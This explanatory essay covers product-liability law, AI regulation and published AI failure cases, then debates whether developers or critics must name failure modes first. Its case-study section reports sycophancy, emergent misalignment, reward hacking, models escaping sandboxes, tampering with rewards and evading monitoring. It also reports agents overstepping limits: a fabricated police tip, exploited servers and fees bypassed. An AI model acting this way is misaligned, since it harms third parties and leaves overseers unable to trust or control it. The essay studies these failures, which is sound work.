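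The United Kingdom's version of the defence referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into negligence, since a company could escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read the law that way. But the judges also explained that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge that existed anywhere, provided that it was accessible at the time, and not on what the particular company or its industry knew.

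According to *The development risks defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court's legal adviser, the Advocate General, had illustrated accessibility with two imaginary studies. An American university publishes the first in an international journal in English. A researcher in Manchuria publishes the second in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Producers should know about the first but not necessarily the second. Hogan Lovells points out that digital search was at an early stage in 1997. A company that can now search and translate the Manchurian journal in minutes would find it much harder to call the study inaccessible.

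Suppose radio signals can make an infusion pump deliver the wrong dose. The manufacturer took no precautions and gave no warning, and a patient is injured. The table shows roughly how each of these rules would treat the manufacturer, depending on who could have known about the danger when it sold the pump.

| Rule | Pump makers generally knew | Only an accessible journal in another field had reported it | Nobody could have discovered it |
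|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as in *Roe* | Liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| *Feldman* | Liable | Liable unless it proves that the report was not reasonably obtainable | Not liable |
| EU directive of 1985 | Liable | Liable | Not liable, unless the country refused the defence |
| *Beshada* | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Many of the failures that people later call unforeseeable belong in the middle column, because somebody had described the problem but not to the people who needed to know. The European rule gives companies a strong reason to look outside their own industry. It gives them less reason to do original research, because they aren't liable for a danger until somebody has made it discoverable. *Beshada* gives them a reason to do that research too, but it also makes them liable for dangers that no amount of research would have revealed.

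Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, apart from free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It keeps the development-risks defence and the reference to the most advanced accessible knowledge. Member states can still refuse the defence, but any new exception to it must be limited to particular kinds of product and justified by the public interest.

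For software, the most important change is the date used to judge whether a defect could have been discovered. Under the 1985 directive, a producer had to show that the defect was undiscoverable when it put the product into circulation. The new defence requires the same for the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can supply updates still has control. Suppose a company releases a diagnostic program in 2027, and researchers publish a way to detect a dangerous flaw in 2029. If the company can still update the program, it can't defend itself against a claim for an injury in 2030 by showing that nobody could have found the flaw in 2027. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release.

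### Why an excuse does not make the claim true

A court ruling that clears a company after its product has hurt someone gives customers little evidence that the product was safe. If Graham had said in 1947 that his ampoules were safe to inject, he would have been wrong, even though the court later ruled in his favour because he had not fallen below the standard of other competent anaesthetists.

Defendants also win for reasons that have even less to do with safety. In the noise litigation, all the claimants except Mrs Baker failed to show that the relevant job had damaged their hearing, but that does not mean their factories were quiet. An employer may win because the only effective precaution was too expensive. The hospital in Chesterfield avoided liability for the jolted ampoules because the person who jolted them could not have expected such a terrible result.

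A finding of no negligence also doesn't establish that a safety claim was justified in the philosophical sense. The claimant usually has to prove negligence, so weak evidence on both sides favours the defendant. Courts also give weight to common practice, and a whole profession can have poor reasons for its common practice. Liability under *Beshada*, meanwhile, doesn't show that a manufacturer's confidence was unreasonable, because the court had decided that the manufacturer's reasons were irrelevant.

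Mance's definition makes the word "safe" ambiguous. In 1980 Mrs Baker's employer could have called its factory safe and been correct in law, by the standards of the time, even though the noise was damaging her hearing. A lawyer deciding whether to penalise the employer needs to know how people regarded 85 decibels in 1980, but that doesn't tell a girl of 15 who is deciding whether to take the job what the noise will do to her ears.

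### Rules for AI

Most of the cases above arose after an injury. Recent AI laws instead require developers to act beforehand, and they differ in how far developers must search for dangers that nobody has pointed out.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Providers must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers therefore have to search for risks, because a risk can be reasonably foreseeable before anyone has foreseen it. But before release they can stop at what is reasonably foreseeable, and they must evaluate other risks only once monitoring after release reveals them. The article also covers only risks that the provider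 can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Article 9 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Providers should check the outcome of that proposal before relying on the original date.

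The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, companies with the most capable models have had to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with the models' advanced capabilities. The Commission's powers to enforce this date from August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which goes further than Article 9 in requiring a search. It names four risks that every signatory must consider:

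- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must then list other risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, drawing on what they know about similar models and past incidents, and decide which are systemic. The code also requires their evaluations to include open-ended testing, to reveal unexpected behaviour as well as to measure known dangers. A company that tested only for the four named risks, however well, would not have followed the code. It is harder to say when a company has searched enough, since the code can't specify what the search should find.

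California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Without that restriction, the thresholds would be a clear failure criterion that applied however the harm came about.

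Developers must therefore assess and manage certain recognised kinds of catastrophe, but nothing in the definition requires them to look for others. Suppose a hospital network relies on a model for dosing advice, and one faulty recommendation kills 60 patients. The deaths exceed California's threshold, but bad advice that involves no deception is not on the law's list. Under the European code, a signatory would at least have to ask beforehand whether its model could endanger public health in ways the four named risks don't cover.

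## What happened when AI models passed their tests and then failed in new ways?

Since 2025, AI developers have published fairly frank accounts of failures that their own tests missed. These accounts describe what the developers were looking for at the time, so readers can check whether anyone had anticipated the failure. Two of the three cases below involve commercial models. The third is an experiment in which training models on flawed computer code changed how they behaved in ordinary conversation.

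### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

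The company had expected the change to be fairly subtle and had not made a point of announcing it, so it made little in the way of a public safety claim. But it had put the model through a review, and releasing it implied that it had passed. The review had four main parts:

- automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness
- sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model to see how it felt, which the company called "vibe checks"
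- safety tests that could block a release, mostly concerned with direct harm by malicious users, along with questions on subjects such as suicide and health
- an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good test results, and it released the model.

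The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. ChatGPT's users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For this update, OpenAI had started to use those ratings as a reward in training, which made the model more likely to give the kind of answer people had approved of. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same ratings to compare versions. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, that tendency would push the model towards flattery in training and then improve its score in the test. Suppose a sound update has a 60 percent chance of winning such a test and a sycophantic one has an 80 percent chance. On the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, a win then scores (0.6 − 0.8)/(0.6 + 0.8), or about −0.14, which makes it slight evidence against the update being sound.

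In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes. The new reward, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and fresher data had each looked beneficial separately, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This sort of interaction is why Bloomfield and Rushby want a completeness claim to cover combinations of hazards.

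People at OpenAI had foreseen the failure, although it looked unforeseen from outside, as the fire hazard on the Nimrod had. They had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers there were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The list of failure modes was therefore incomplete, even though the Model Spec already included the missing one.

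As far as anyone knows, the claim that the update had passed its safety tests was true. It was too broad if people took it to mean that the model would not harm its users, because the tests dealt mostly with users who want to do harm, whereas sycophancy harms people who want advice. OpenAI had not adapted the tests to a change in how people used ChatGPT. It wrote that even a year earlier it had not seen people use ChatGPT as much for deeply personal advice, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

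Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. The promise may matter more for the next failure, because the testers' unease was the only sign in the review of a problem nobody had named. How much weight such unease deserves depends on how often testers are uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

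### Insecure code and general malice

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of one particular job. In 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, showed that this can also cause large, unexpected changes in how the model behaves outside that job.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment that it builds on, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a set of models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security vulnerabilities. A typical vulnerability is a login page that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, which lets an attacker type in commands. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when given general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model designed for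 programming.

Betley and colleagues used two comparisons to narrow down why models fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code in general isn't the cause. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that was presented as educational didn't either, so the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment. Perhaps a model that learns to give people flawed code without warning them also learns to act like the kind of assistant that would do so. The comparisons fit this explanation but don't prove it.

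Later work found the effect after training on other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models, one fine-tuned on medical material, one on financial material and one on sports material. The researchers gave each model 168 prompts from outside its subject, ran each prompt eight times, and counted the misaligned answers.

| Subject of fine-tuning | Misaligned answers out of 1,344 | Rate |
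|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3% |

At these rates, the failure is easy to find if a tester asks about the right things. Ten prompts drawn at random from the 168 would have a better than 95 percent chance of getting at least one misaligned answer from the medical model. But someone who had fine-tuned a model for medical work would more naturally test it on medicine. Butler and Finelli's impossibly long tests are for faults that are very rare in normal use. This failure was common, but it lay outside the area where a tester would think to look, like the fault in the navigation program that fails at the equator and has only been tested in Europe.

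The researchers also measured the effect of fine-tuning without relying on what each model wrote. They took pairs of prewritten answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and calculated whether fine-tuning had made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. It had for at least 49 of 50 pairs in every model, and for nine out of ten in a smaller set used as a check. These results are not fully independent, because the medical model had generated the misaligned answers and the researchers had selected the 50 pairs from its output. But the finance and sports models shifted by similar amounts, which suggests that training on different subjects changes models in a similar way.

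Developers have more reason to worry if this can happen without anyone choosing bad training data. Much of a model's training now consists of tasks marked by a program, and a model can sometimes get a high mark by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2025 about a model trained on real coding tasks from the development of Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

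Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a larger version of the experiment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible, then put it through simulations in which another model made up the results of its actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox (the isolated computer system meant to contain it) and attacked other simulated systems. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

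*Re-Emergent Misalignment* places the original finding within existing research on the limits of alignment and on unexpected behaviour, so developers already had some general reason for caution. But someone testing a coding assistant wouldn't know from such a general warning to ask the assistant about anything other than code. An entry for "spurious echoes" would have been similarly unhelpful at Thule.

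Most people would recognise toxic answers as a failure, but apparently nobody knew that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could produce them. Researchers built the fine-tuned models to study them, and nobody had made a safety claim about them, only a false assumption. A company that fine-tunes a model and then cites the original model's safety results would be making a safety claim, and these experiments undercut that claim even if the company's model is harmless.

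Anthropic now checks training environments as well as the finished model. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. These checks can remove a cause of misalignment without anyone predicting how a misaligned model would behave, but only if people act on the results. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms.

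### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was in an automated exercise, making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One page described the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

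Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", although they did forbid Claude to open or use accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive. Whether the model broke the rules depends on whether a false murder tip is "destructive", which it might be if a detective spent a week following it up. The ban on sending anything destructive was broad enough to cover the tip in hindsight, but it was too vague to prevent Claude from sending it.

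The tip was one of several incidents that the company disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the model's own tool for fetching pages

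In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool that a university hosted. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands. In another, Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". It described most of them as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, but it thought the fake murder tip to police was probably just example content for the exercise.

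Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, though a note on Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anyone counting known failures in August would have counted this run as a success, because nobody had yet judged it.

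What Anthropic wrote on 31 August, four weeks before it found the tip, helps explain the delay. The company had built monitoring for its internal coding agents but admitted that this work had not covered evaluations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers check one transcript in 20, they have a 95 percent chance of missing a single bad run.

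There had been plenty of warning that Claude might do something unwanted on the real internet. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It said that earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, had already described a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In August it advised that every evaluation prompt should state which actions are permitted. This advice came about six weeks after the murder tip and addresses the same weakness.

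Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". That statement may well be correct, because Anthropic considers the behaviour it disclosed in October significantly less severe. But a reader in September could easily have taken it to mean that nothing else had gone wrong.

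The murder tip is another case of an incomplete list. Anyone who sends an AI agent to random live websites with a list of forbidden actions is relying on the claim that it will do no harm if it avoids them. That claim was false here, unless "destructive" covers the tip. It also seems poorly supported, even allowing for hindsight. Forms are one of the main ways a visitor to a website can affect anything outside it, so someone who spent a few minutes asking what a visitor could do would probably have thought of them.

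Since then Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works, and it is changing how it trains its models. It has also built tools that blocked every reported case in testing. That result is encouraging for those four categories, but it is little evidence that the tools would block a fifth, because the company already knew about the cases when it tested the tools. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders from kinds of behaviour that nobody has listed, as long as the cut-off works, but it also prevents tests that need live websites. According to Stan, US officials responded by saying that AI companies must notify people affected by security incidents involving their models.

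### Why these cases give no failure rate

Passing tests is also becoming weaker evidence of safety. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and those that do may behave better than they otherwise would.

These three cases were included because something went wrong, so they don't show how often models that pass their tests later fail. Few people would have studied the review of GPT-4o's April update if OpenAI had not withdrawn the update. The 26.8 percent figure is the share of the medical model's answers that were misaligned, and researchers were studying that model because it was misaligned. A company can't use that figure to estimate how likely its own fine-tuned model is to go wrong.

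Anthropic's scans come closer to giving a rate, but that rate depends almost entirely on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The smaller scan covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The larger one included many transcripts in which Claude may have had no opportunity to break into anything. Both figures also leave out any incidents the scans missed.

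Published cases may understate the problem, because a company that never searches its transcripts has no incidents to report. They may also make testing look less useful than it is, because they leave out most of the failures that developers caught in time, such as the reward hacking that led Anthropic to discard three days of training in February. To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to choose a group of models before knowing how they turned out and watch all of them equally closely, including those that seemed fine.

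## Who should have to name a possible failure first, the developer or the critic?

A critic says an AI system might be dangerous, and its developer asks how. The critic answers that the developer hasn't shown it to be safe. Each wants the other to be specific first. Manheim thought either of them could say what would count as unsafe, but even if they agree on that, they can still disagree about who has to describe a way the system could fail.

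### The demand for a demonstration

Computer security specialists have a slogan for critics, "POC || GTFO", which is a rude way of saying "show a proof of concept or leave". A proof of concept is a working demonstration of an attack. lc's LessWrong post *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* explains that critics get no credit for arguing that a product has a flaw, however convincingly, until somebody demonstrates the flaw, ideally in a product that people use or at least in a toy program.

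The post gives several reasons for this. People remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, so anyone who lists everything that could go wrong will look wise when half of it happens. Security researchers can also expect higher salaries when threats seem larger. And it is easy to describe an attack that would convince an average engineer but fail in practice because of a small technical detail.

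The main illustration is an imagined conversation about fingerd, a network program from the 1980s. A critic warns its developer that the programming language C makes it easy to corrupt a computer's memory by accident. The two guess how an attacker might exploit this and agree on a defence, but the guess is wrong, and years later most of the internet goes down. In a second version, the developer insists on a demonstration. The critic spends eight weeks on one and discovers how the attack really works. A message that is too long can overwrite the address of the code the program runs next, making it run instructions hidden in the message. The two then choose a defence against that attack.

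lc admits that the internet still goes down in the second version, once an attacker finds a way around the new defence. The demonstration helped because engineers need an accurate description of a failure mode to block it, as they did at Thule. But the critic was right to worry eight weeks before there was anything to demonstrate. The story is a good argument for demanding demonstrations before choosing a repair, and a poor one for ignoring a worry until somebody has proved it.

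A related charge is that critics pick their worries without evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, described this mistake in *Privileging the Hypothesis*. In his example, the police in a town of a million people have no clues about a murder, and a detective suggests considering Mortimer Snodgrass. If each piece of evidence halves the number of suspects, the police need about 20 pieces to get from a million suspects to one, and about 17 of those to get down to ten. By starting with Snodgrass, the detective has skipped nearly all of this work.

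Someone who predicts that a pump will fail because of radio interference, with no evidence about radio, makes the same mistake. Saying only that the pump probably has a fault nobody has listed avoids it, just as the police in Yudkowsky's town can say that somebody committed the murder without having a reason to suspect anyone in particular.

### Testable predictions

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, is the best-known recent version of the developer's complaint. It criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will develop preferences very different from people's, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

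Barnett and colleagues want a theory that is supported by evidence and makes predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then said that their theory had been compatible with such models all along. Without specific evidence, they say, it is implausible that friendly models are hiding murderous aims, just as it is implausible that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone.

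The demand for predictions is fair, especially when a book's title says that everyone dies. The cookie comparison is weaker, because people trust a colleague's cookies after long experience with colleagues, who hardly ever poison anyone. People have only a few years' experience with language models, and no experience with AIs that could overpower them.

When somebody reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so the case for expecting it has to rest partly on logic. That may be true, but if the critic's theory predicts nothing unusual until the disaster, nothing people see beforehand can support it.

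If the theory that AI will lead to disaster and the theory that it will be safe predict friendly chatbots today equally strongly, then seeing friendly chatbots doesn't favour either theory. Suppose instead that friendly chatbots are 80 percent likely if the disaster theory is true and 95 percent likely if the safety theory is true. Seeing them should then reduce the odds of disaster by about a sixth, which is too little to move someone from serious worry to confidence.

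Barnett and colleagues are also optimistic because engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them, and language models have become much more controllable in the same way. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a long middle period, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. This argument doesn't need a list of failure modes, since engineers can wait for each one to appear. It assumes that people will notice the failures and that the early ones will be small enough to survive. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false murder tip, which bears on the first assumption, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny the second. A developer who relies on fixing problems as they arise should therefore give the critic some evidence for both.

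### Naming an assumption instead of an attack

The classic statement of the critic's side is Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017. In it, a security professional called Coral tells a philanthropist called Amber that many programmers can manage "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. People with a "security mindset", Coral explains, also ask which of their own assumptions might be false and try to rely on fewer of them.

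A programmer worried about thieves might hide the file of users' passwords, then encrypt it and hide the key. A better system stores only a scrambled version of each password, which can't feasibly be turned back into the original. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what they type and compares the result with the stored version. Someone who steals the file still can't log in with it. The designer didn't have to predict how a thief would get the file, because the system doesn't depend on keeping it secret.

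Some companies sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, presumably assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive misdirected messages, some containing bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A critic could have asked the companies in advance how they knew where replies went, without having a particular attack in mind.

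Coral treats crashes in the same way. She thinks a crash already shows that the programmer's beliefs about the system are false, whereas an ordinary programmer may refuse to call it critical until someone demonstrates that an attacker could use it to steal data. In safety-case terms, the crash is an undercutting defeater. The developers of Firefox work partly on this principle. They have treated crashes that corrupt memory as security flaws, presuming that someone could exploit at least some of them with enough effort. That presumption is reasonable because attackers have exploited many similar crashes before.

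Coral advises developers to write down the story that explains why their system is safe, in terms that don't mention success or failure. She would have them claim that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, rather than that nobody can guess the password. Fifty bits means roughly that a guesser faces 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, equally likely possibilities. A second claim is that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. That claim depends on three further beliefs: that the system accepts one guess a second on each connection, that the attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections.

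If all this is true, the attacker has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a given password. A critic can now object that an attacker could plausibly use a million connections, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 430. That objection is specific and useful without identifying a flaw in the software, but the critic could make it only because the developer had named a possible failure first.

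Developers are also better placed to go first, since they usually know more about the system. The New Jersey court gave a similar reason for making drug companies prove that a danger was unknowable. In MIRI's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber objects that a company can't plan for security before it knows how people will use its product, because the plan would turn out to be wrong. Coral agrees that the plan will probably be wrong, but says it is still worth writing down because the company can use it to notice when one of its beliefs has proved false.

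### Two disputes that people confuse

If a critic tells a software company that its login page has a particular flaw, the company can fairly ask for a demonstration, because the critic has picked one possibility out of a great many. But suppose the company announces that it is 99.9999 percent sure its software has no critical flaws, and the critic says this is too confident. Replying "name one" doesn't address that objection, because the critic hasn't claimed that any particular flaw exists.

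The company's figure implies a one in a million chance of a critical flaw. To justify that figure from past performance alone, developers would need, by the rule of three, a record of about three million similar claims, none of them wrong. Yet large software companies with excellent engineers release security fixes every month.

The critic can also point out that the company's reasoning might contain a mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it does, and that software whose safety argument is mistaken has a 1 in 100 chance of a critical flaw. This alone gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of a flaw, ten times the total risk the company allowed. Even though nobody has named a flaw, the company has to lower its confidence or explain why the numbers are wrong.

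The two disputes get mixed up when a critic gives an example only to illustrate the doubt, and the developer shows that the example wouldn't work and thinks the matter is settled. Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that 99.9999 percent confidence in safety is too high and then talk as if they had shown that disaster is likely, even though the right figure might be 99.9 percent. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 95 percent is making a definite claim, which needs as much support as the developer's.

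Software has a long history of confident claims that proved false, whereas advanced AI has hardly any history. That is an objection to judging AI claims by software's record, but a missing record can't justify extreme confidence in either direction. Without one, the critic can't say how far wrong the developer is, and the developer has no evidence for claiming, say, 99.999% confidence instead of 99%.

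A reader of lc's post suggested softening the slogan to "POC || admit you're unsure", partly because nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence. Under this better rule, a critic needs a demonstration before claiming to know that a system will fail, and a developer needs a good argument for safety before claiming to know that it won't.

Flaws are also becoming easier to demonstrate. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, AI has become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Asking critics for a proof of concept therefore burdens them less than it did, and a serious attempt that fails is better evidence of safety. However, that evidence may not last. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) quotes a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking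 countries, that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". For example, HAWK's designers could have asked its critics for the missing symmetry in May 2026 and heard nothing, although an AI model had found it by the end of July.

### From "we can't tell" to "it will be fine"

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander named one way of avoiding the question. The safe uncertainty fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of this. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that extinction is one distant possibility among many, so people should "take the plunge".

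Alexander looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. He suggested that Cowen might have meant that things very rarely wipe out humanity. But nobody knows which past events the starship resembles, and the same problem applies to AI. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander countered that in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

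Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. That would make it 1 percent likely only if all the outcomes were equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing additional harmless outcomes. In the last version Alexander considers, people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. He compares this to early assurances that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

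This is a little unfair to Cowen, who also argued that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society adapts, so the longer people think about the future in the abstract, the gloomier they become. That bias is plausible and is a reason to discount some frightening stories, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

Alexander's own advice to give a statement a probability of 50 percent under total uncertainty isn't much better. If engineers gave each of a pump's ten independent failure modes a 50 percent chance of being harmless, they would give the pump less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe. If they asked only whether the pump was safe, they would give it a 50 percent chance. Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 percent, and a developer is entitled to ask how he got that number. Uncertainty alone can't establish that a system is dangerous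 or that it is safe.

### How much evidence is enough

A reader of Astral Codex Ten described the dispute as "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise, and the other assumes the system is risky until somebody proves it safe. Philosophers of science have a way to choose between these assumptions based on inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

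Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judging how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on the consequences of error. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should require much better evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is correct.

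Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier stages of research. Pathologists had looked at the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer raises more false alarms, while not counting them misses more real cases. People who grade an AI model's borderline answers face the same choice. Douglas also warned against letting values take the place of evidence. The severity of a possible outcome is a reason to demand more evidence of safety, but not to think the outcome more likely.

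The effect on a decision is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, H the harm if a company releases it and it is, and B the benefit lost if the company holds back a system that was safe. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if

p × H < (1 − p) × B

which is the same as

p < B / (B + H)

Suppose a company could use the same model to suggest recipes or to advise hospitals on drug doses. In either case, holding back a safe model would lose £1 million in benefits. Releasing a dangerous one would cause £9 million of harm if used for recipes and £199 million if used for drug doses.

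| Use | Lost benefit (B) | Harm (H) | Release if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | £1 million | £9 million | 10% |
| Drug doses | £1 million | £199 million | 0.5% |

The developer thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that the model is dangerous in either the recipe service or the hospital's drug-dose service, and would release it for both. Without naming a failure mode, a critic points out that 2 in 100 similar models turned out to be dangerous in ways their developers hadn't listed. If the developer accepts 2 percent as the better figure, it can still release the recipe service but not the hospital service. It is therefore reasonable for the developer to ask for a specific failure mode before reconsidering the recipe service, but not before reconsidering the hospital service, because the critic's general doubt is large enough to change only the hospital decision.

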